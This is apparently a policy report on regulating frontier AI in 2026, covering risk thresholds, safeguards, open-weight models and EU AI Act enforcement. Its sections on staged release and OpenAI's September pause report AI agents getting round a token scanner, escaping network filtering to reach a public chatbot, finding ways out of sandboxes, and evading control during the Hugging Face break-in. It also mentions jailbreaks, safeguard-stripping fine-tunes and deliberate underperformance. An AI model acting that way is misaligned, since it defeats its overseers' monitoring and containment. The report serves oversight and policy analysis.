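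David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which Sacks wrote that a bill Anthropic drafted with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argues that compliance costs would give the richest laboratories an advantage over smaller ones. His figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's unless the largest models use far more operations than most Claude models, and people outside the companies can't resolve the discrepancy without published figures.

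A rough calculation supports part of Sacks's case. If renting one of the chips described above costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford the smaller run. McCandlish replies that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and more of its models would come under the rules.

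#### Compute as a cheap first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds need them only to identify, at almost no cost, the few developers among thousands that warrant a closer look, not to measure danger. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can prepare, and the regulator can apply the threshold without running the model. A firm that adapts someone else's model for dentists can tell immediately that it is exempt. Companies above the threshold then run the expensive tests, and the results determine which safeguards they need.

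If the threshold is only a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one, which only causes some unnecessary work. This favours a low threshold with light initial duties and some way to correct mistakes. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold.

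Wang and colleagues would still use technical proxies sparingly. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, fear that the EU's compute threshold misses small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while it covers large ones with little role in society. The case for using compute is strongest for dangers that grow with a model's general ability, such as finding software flaws. It is much weaker for discrimination in hiring, because a small model can reject applicants as unfairly as a large one.

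### Tested capability

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something specific, however much compute it took to train. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' own safety frameworks name in advance an ability that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Developers then test whether a model has that ability, for example with an uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack.

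A law could use this capability threshold, and developers could not avoid it by training efficiently with less compute. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. These tests can take weeks, so requiring them of every developer would be expensive for small firms. Requiring them only of developers that already suspect a danger would exempt careless ones. In practice, a capability threshold needs a cheaper initial test to decide which models to examine, and compute is the usual candidate.

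Which models the rules cover also depends heavily on the test the law uses. The models of 2025 would probably have crossed a threshold based on written biology questions, yet they barely helped novices complete laboratory work. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can test its model with poor tools or too little time.

The AI Act sets its capability threshold at "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve. A model that can guide a beginner through a company's network in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues add that ordinary models can also do widespread damage through manipulation, discrimination and false answers.

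### A biology model that the EU's definition may miss

Any of these cutoffs can fail at an earlier step, when the rule defines what it applies to. ESM3 is a family of models that take part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and fill in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, run on the developer's servers behind safety filters.

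In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps from wanting to carry out a biological attack to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They based this judgement on their reading of the model's documentation, not on experiments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk.

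The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and the Act is ambiguous about whether ESM3 is one. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) suggests that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which fits ESM3. The Commission's guidelines set a narrower indicative test: more than 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines explain that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they give models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that fall outside the category.

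Qureshi and colleagues seem to be wrong that even the smallest version of ESM3 passes the compute part of this test. They say it used 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but they also report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, from which the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ for the version with 98 billion parameters, so their figure is probably for that one. The smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries them most, would then fail both parts of the test.

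They propose four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to include many different tasks within biology, then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The AI Act allows this below 10²⁵, and its list of criteria for such decisions mentions biological sequences.
- It could revise its guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test of generality within a specialised field. It needs nobody else's consent to do so.
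- Lawmakers could amend the AI Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose. This is the sturdiest solution and the slowest.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses or its planned rules on biotechnology. Export controls would not stop misuse inside the EU.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step and would combine it with new guidelines. A wider definition would also cover tools that scientists use to design vaccines and treatments, so the Commission would have to decide which of them are dangerous enough to justify the extra work. Designation also cannot recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

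### The size or spending of the company

A threshold can also apply to the developer. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had annual revenue of more than $500 million. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, uses spending instead of revenue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cover a developer that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations.

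Accountants already audit revenue, so a regulator can check it easily. Research spending is harder to check, because the law has to define which research counts as frontier work. But a rule about the company can cover everything that happens inside it, including models it never releases. That is partly why the approach appealed to Ball and Ramakrishnan, and the July break-in, in which an unreleased model did most of the work, has strengthened their case.

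Money is a poor guide to danger in other respects. A revenue threshold alone would cover a supermarket chain that trains a small model to predict demand for milk, but could exempt a small team with efficient methods and hardly any income that publishes a powerful open-weight model. Companies can also grow past a threshold very quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A threshold of $1 billion would probably have missed the company in 2023. It now spends that much on computing about every ten days, though part of this pays for serving customers.

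A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by contracting out research or recording it as product engineering. Moving the research to a subsidiary is less likely to work, since SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

California may also drop the threshold for some duties. In November 2026 the state proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). No small developer would escape the standards, but the start-ups that thresholds protect would also have to comply. How much that matters depends on how demanding the standards are.

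### Use

Under a use-based rule, a firm that offers software for ranking job applicants has the same duties whether its model is large or small. The regulator has to establish what the product is for, where it operates and whom it affects. Agencies and courts have long experience doing this for hiring, lending and medical advice, which is one reason Wang and colleagues prefer use-based rules.

Regulators can also count users. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. Their example is Grok, whose sexualised images spread widely because the image generator was connected to X, a connection that measuring compute would not have revealed.

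Rules that depend on how AI is used work badly when nobody declares the use. A recruiter can paste 200 applications into an ordinary chatbot, and a fraudster won't disclose the fraud. These rules also come too late to prevent accidents during development, since the agents that entered Hugging Face were still being tested. A seller might evade the rules by forbidding customers to use its product for hiring while knowing that many do. The rules could also subject a program that only corrects spelling in job applications to the same requirements as one that ranks them.

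A law's wording can also confuse different kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues point to a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which covers systems that generate content but demands the "factors in the data" behind each output. A bank could identify those factors for its loan-scoring system, but the developer of a chatbot trained on much of the internet could not.

### When a second company modifies a model

Few companies train a model from scratch, but many adapt an existing one. If each of these companies became responsible for the whole model, a firm with three engineers might have to document training data it has never seen. Exempting them all, however, would let a company turn a safe model into a dangerous one without having to explain the change to anyone.

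The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settle this with another compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. If the model does not have systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only its changes. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released.

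This spares nearly every firm that fine-tunes a model for its own customers, but it still relies on compute, which is a weak measure of danger. Retraining the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with harmful requests could remove many of its safeguards. By the same formula, that would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the original compute.

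A separate provision of the AI Act assigns responsibility by use. A company that takes a general-purpose system and gives it a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not changed the model's parameters. The software company in the hiring example would therefore have its own duties. But a firm that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result as an ordinary chatbot could avoid being covered by either test.

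## Which safeguards reduce the risks, and what can a law require?

A law must specify what the companies it covers have to do. Developers can reduce risks while training a model, add safeguards to the finished product, and control their own staff and computers. Other organisations can make society more resilient, for example by fixing software flaws before criminals exploit them. Most of these measures are still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are making some of them legal requirements.

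### Safeguards in training

In *refusal training*, the developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware. The model still has the knowledge, and a determined user can often get it to answer by rewording the request. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that doing so was getting harder. Finding a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. These times reflect all of a product's safeguards, so refusal training accounts for only part of the increase.

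A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and left texts that could help make a biological weapon out of some models' training data. These filtered models performed much worse on questions about dangerous biology and as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, and the protection lasted through 300 million tokens.

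A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can probably drop papers on a few viruses without much loss, but hacking requires many of the same skills as good programming.

### Filters and account monitoring

A *classifier* is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's version with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden information out of a Claude model. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points but increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited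 the public to attack a demonstration version, and four people got through all eight levels within days.

A classifier checks what a user asks, which may not reveal the user's purpose. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal can ask about the same software flaw. Developers therefore also look at who is asking. OpenAI offers some cybersecurity and biology abilities only to vetted professionals, and its investigators search for misuse across several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

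Account monitoring usually limits harm after it has begun. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had noticed suspicious accounts in September and closed them over about ten days of investigation. By then the attackers, whose intrusion was largely automated, had entered a few of their roughly thirty targets.

### When several layers fail together

Because every safeguard misses something, developers use several. Suppose 100,000 harmful requests reach a product that has refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on replies, and each layer misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

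0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, which is 100 requests.

Now suppose that 5% of the requests use a disguise that none of the layers recognises. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. But all 5,000 disguised requests get through, along with about 14 others, for a total about 50 times as high as in the first case. If the three layers miss exactly the same requests, 10,000 get through and the second and third layers add nothing. An inspector should therefore test the layers together and check whether they share a weakness, perhaps because the developer trained them all on the same examples.

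Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If account monitoring stops that person after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%.

### Control inside the company

Filters and monitoring offer no protection against someone who steals a model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. According to the report, no company could yet reach the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, without government help. Evidence on how well security works is thin because companies disclose few attempted thefts, and a company that knows of no theft may have failed to notice one.

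*Staged release* means giving a model to a few people first and expanding access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a useful trial of this approach, in which the company gave some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task the model tried to fetch other systems' private answers, and when a scanner blocked its login token, it disguised the token to get past the scanner. The company's tests before this release had not revealed such behaviour.

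OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but OpenAI did not publish the share they caught. It rated every missed action as low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out, and another assessor might have rated it as more severe.

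Releasing an AI system to a small group first limits the damage, but that group may not include the people who would cause the most harm. For example, staff who test a coding agent are unlikely to use it as a criminal would.

### From a test result to an action

A safety framework is meant to commit a company to safety measures before it has a finished model and customers waiting. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three frameworks, found that all three set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards were insufficient.

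OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks areas of ability that could lead to severe harm, including cyberattacks, and its highest danger level is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that its Astra model might have reached that level. It began to monitor all use of Astra with tools; previously, it had required monitoring only for certain training and tests. It also kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more isolated computers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

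Further tests confirmed the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, states that with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Because of this rating, Astra needed stronger safeguards for its release.

The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber risk. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its own temporary pause soon afterwards.

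These pauses are evidence that frameworks and incidents can change a company's behavior. But the company still sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results, and can revise the framework. A framework may also fail to cover the situations in which danger arises. After its agents caused damage during testing, OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

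A law can require developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any changes. A developer that breaks its commitments can then be punished, but one with a lax framework can comply easily unless the law also sets minimum contents. The law could sensibly require frameworks to cover models used only by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements, covers such models only in some cases.

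### What OpenAI changed after its September pause

OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

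Two safeguards failed and a third worked. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the affected run and planned to retrain that model from scratch.

Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. Software sandboxes restrict what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. OpenAI has its strongest models attack these barriers, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings let the company repair weaknesses before an agent in training exploits them, but they also make it hard to believe that the models have found every weakness.

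A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the central system goes down.

OpenAI also wants written safety arguments, known as *safety cases*, before frontier training continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Operators in other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

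The September escape shows both the use and the weakness of safety cases. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was false. But because the company had written it down, its staff could see which part of the argument no longer held and what they had to prove before resuming.

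*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future rules. Laws could also require OpenAI's other measures, and inspectors could check compliance.

| Measure | What a rule could demand | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | No route from frontier training to the live internet | Network settings, and whether hired attackers can find a way out |
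| Monitoring | An alert within a set time of a serious violation | How long an alert takes after the inspector stages a violation |
| Power to halt | All output stops within a set time of an order | An unannounced drill, including one with the central system switched off |
| Safety case | A written argument before a run starts or resumes | Whether evidence supports each assumption, and what happens if one fails |
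| Review between stages | Approval before staff use and again before public release | Dated decisions and the test results behind them |

A rule that only required a halt within 35 seconds would not cover most of the delay in September, when people had known about the problem for hours. OpenAI's August procedure aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false or pause the work. Even if all goes to plan, an agent might run for an hour before the 35-second limit starts. A useful rule would set separate time limits for detection, decision and shutdown.

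These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored, and said that isolating its research had caused great cost and delay. The largest developers can afford this more easily than a start-up can. So far, almost all the evidence that the new measures work also comes from OpenAI, and it covers only a few weeks.

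### Safeguards outside the AI company

Some safeguards work no matter which AI model an attacker uses. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI can help. In DARPA's hacking competition, AI systems repaired 43 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted. But a repair protects only those who install it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in devices such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. AI that finds flaws faster will help attackers during those weeks unless organisations also install repairs faster. A law can require suppliers to provide updates, and can require hospitals or power companies to install them promptly.

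Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the buyer. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers tested computer designs and did not make the proteins. Screening also fails if a buyer can go to a seller that does not screen, so requiring every seller to screen would add more protection than further improvements by companies that already do.

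AI companies can attach labels or hidden marks to generated images, sound and video. Even with warning labels, viewers in the experiment described earlier missed most AI-made videos. Labels also get lost before they reach viewers. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a standard digital label to eight social platforms, and only one told users that it wasn't real. A law would have to bind platforms as well as developers, but fraudsters would still use tools that add no label.

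### What experts expected to work

A regulator cannot test every measure before choosing. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to assess 27 measures instead. Of the 303 specialists they invited in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination, 76 completed the survey. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

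| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective, from lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filters on requests and replies | 51–84% |

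Almost two thirds of respondents included outside audits among the ten measures they chose. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Doubt was greatest about identity checks on customers, removing knowledge from trained models, and sharing safety cases.

These percentages measure expectations under favourable conditions. Participants had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. A badly run audit might achieve very little. The survey also left out costs, so participants could agree that a measure would work and still oppose it. Only 7.9% of participants worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the survey may have missed people who know which measures are hard to implement.

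Later experiments have begun to measure the effects of safeguards, and the results don't always match expert opinion. Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues feared that filtering training data would be laborious and would weaken models generally. O'Brien and colleagues found no general weakening in their small models. The trial of Anthropic's classifiers measured both benefits and drawbacks, which the survey could not do for filters.

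The measures experts favour most, including incident reports and audits, are harder to test. They reduce harm only if someone acts on the findings, so researchers would have to compare companies or countries with and without them over several years. Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

### Why open-weight models are different

Many of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot block their requests, close their accounts, halt a run or withdraw a dangerous version. Users can also leave out the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives more durable protection, because the model has less knowledge for users to recover.

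The benefits of open weights also come from the developer's loss of control. Researchers can examine and alter the model without asking its developer, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a small firm can build a product without fearing that its supplier will raise the price or withdraw the model. In July, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack on it because commercial products would not. If only a few companies can offer capable models, they gain more power over everyone who depends on those models.

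Supporters of open release argue that a regulator should look at a model's *marginal* risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that from search engines, textbooks and models already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Critics can reply that a series of releases may add a great deal of risk even if each adds little.

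A developer can measure part of the marginal risk before releasing a model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. It added at most a little to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. A law could require such a test, and require developers to offer a model through their own servers for some months before releasing the weights. But users may find better ways to improve the model after its release, when nobody can recall it.

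The case for open release is therefore strongest for a model that adds little to those already available, and weakest for the first model to reach a dangerous ability. Even holding that first model back may only delay open access to the ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. A delay of that length does most good if software companies and DNA sellers use it to strengthen their defences.

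## What does the European Union require, and how is it enforced?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes several of these safeguards mandatory. Much of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. It sets conditions on some, such as ranking job applicants, and bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, "nudify" apps, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users they are talking to a machine.

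A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It sets basic duties for every developer that offers such a model in the EU, and further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this chapter through its AI Office.

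### Two tiers of duties

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
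| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

Article 53 contains the first four duties. The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model, and lists the number of parameters, the origin of the data, and the computing and energy used. The AI Office can ask for it at any time. Firms that build on the model receive separate information, enough to understand what the model can and cannot do. In the hiring example, the software company would receive this information but the supermarket would not, because the article covers only firms that build the model into a system.

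EU copyright law lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right, for example in a machine-readable notice on a website. A developer's copyright policy must explain how the developer finds and respects such notices. For the public summary, the developer fills in a Commission template, listing the main data collections and describing other sources. According to the Maltese data protection regulator, the template should help copyright owners exercise their rights (IDPC, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*). An author could learn from the summary that a developer had used a particular collection of books, but probably not whether it had used a particular novel.

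The last four duties come from Article 55 and concern large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

#### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51 contains the capability test and the presumption at 10²⁵ operations described earlier. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it, so the notice may be due before training begins. The developer can include evidence in the notice that the model is an exception, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

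The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, data, test results and number of users. The law presumes a large effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A model trained with far less compute than the threshold could therefore enter the upper tier if thousands of companies rely on it. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

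#### The exemption for open models

A model counts as open under the Act only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the developer publishes its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, so some models that anyone can download do not qualify.

The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already gives other firms much of the information the documentation would contain. The release does not reveal what the developer trained on, so the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. The upper tier, for very capable models, has no exemption, so developers must assess and reduce a model's risks even if they publish its weights.

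### From identifying a risk to reporting it

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

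Suppose the coding model from the earlier example took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its developer has signed the code. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, the developer must have a safety framework that covers each of the steps below, and must give the AI Office a copy.

It starts by identifying the model's risks. Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to public health, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. One scenario for the coding model would be the beginner who holds a company's files to ransom.

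The developer then analyses each risk by collecting published research and data on similar models, testing its own model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a reasoned judgement. The tests must draw out the model's full ability and allow for the possibility that it is underperforming on purpose. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations can do this work.

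The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define levels of risk in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a margin for error. If the coding model reaches an unacceptable level, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. But the developer chooses the levels. The code sets no limit on how many beginners out of 100 may break into a practice network, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions.

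The safeguards can include most of those in the previous section, such as filtering training data, blocking dangerous requests and releasing a model in stages. The developer also has to state which kinds of thieves it is defending against, including its own employees, and protect the model's weights against them.

By the time the model goes on the market, the developer should have given the AI Office a report on the tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them. The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version. It does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. The developer must update the report if later events undermine the report's reasoning, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

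After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
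| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Who signed the code, and what the others must show

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's general-purpose AI (GPAI) code. Meta is the most prominent developer that refused to sign. In 2025 xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code.

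Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it meets each duty by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signing does not prove compliance, though the Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

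### What the AI Office can do

For the first year, the Commission could not compel developers to do anything. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer discuss the developer's risk assessments. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases in which they fall short.

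A case from spring 2026 shows the limits of that arrangement. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. According to IAPP, a spokesperson said that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would ensure access to Mythos if needed.

| Power since 2 August 2026 | What it allows | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
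| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents, test results and other information | First sent on 24 August, with later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Order a developer to comply or add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
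| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before ordering any measures, it can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct.

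The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore an information request or deny access to a model. But Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets the same maximum for these violations as for others. The lower figures come from Article 99, which applies them to misleading information given to national authorities.

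These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). An implementing regulation has governed the procedure since 10 August. It covers how developers must give inspectors access to a model and how the Commission selects outside experts, and it lets a company see the file and respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

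### What it has done so far

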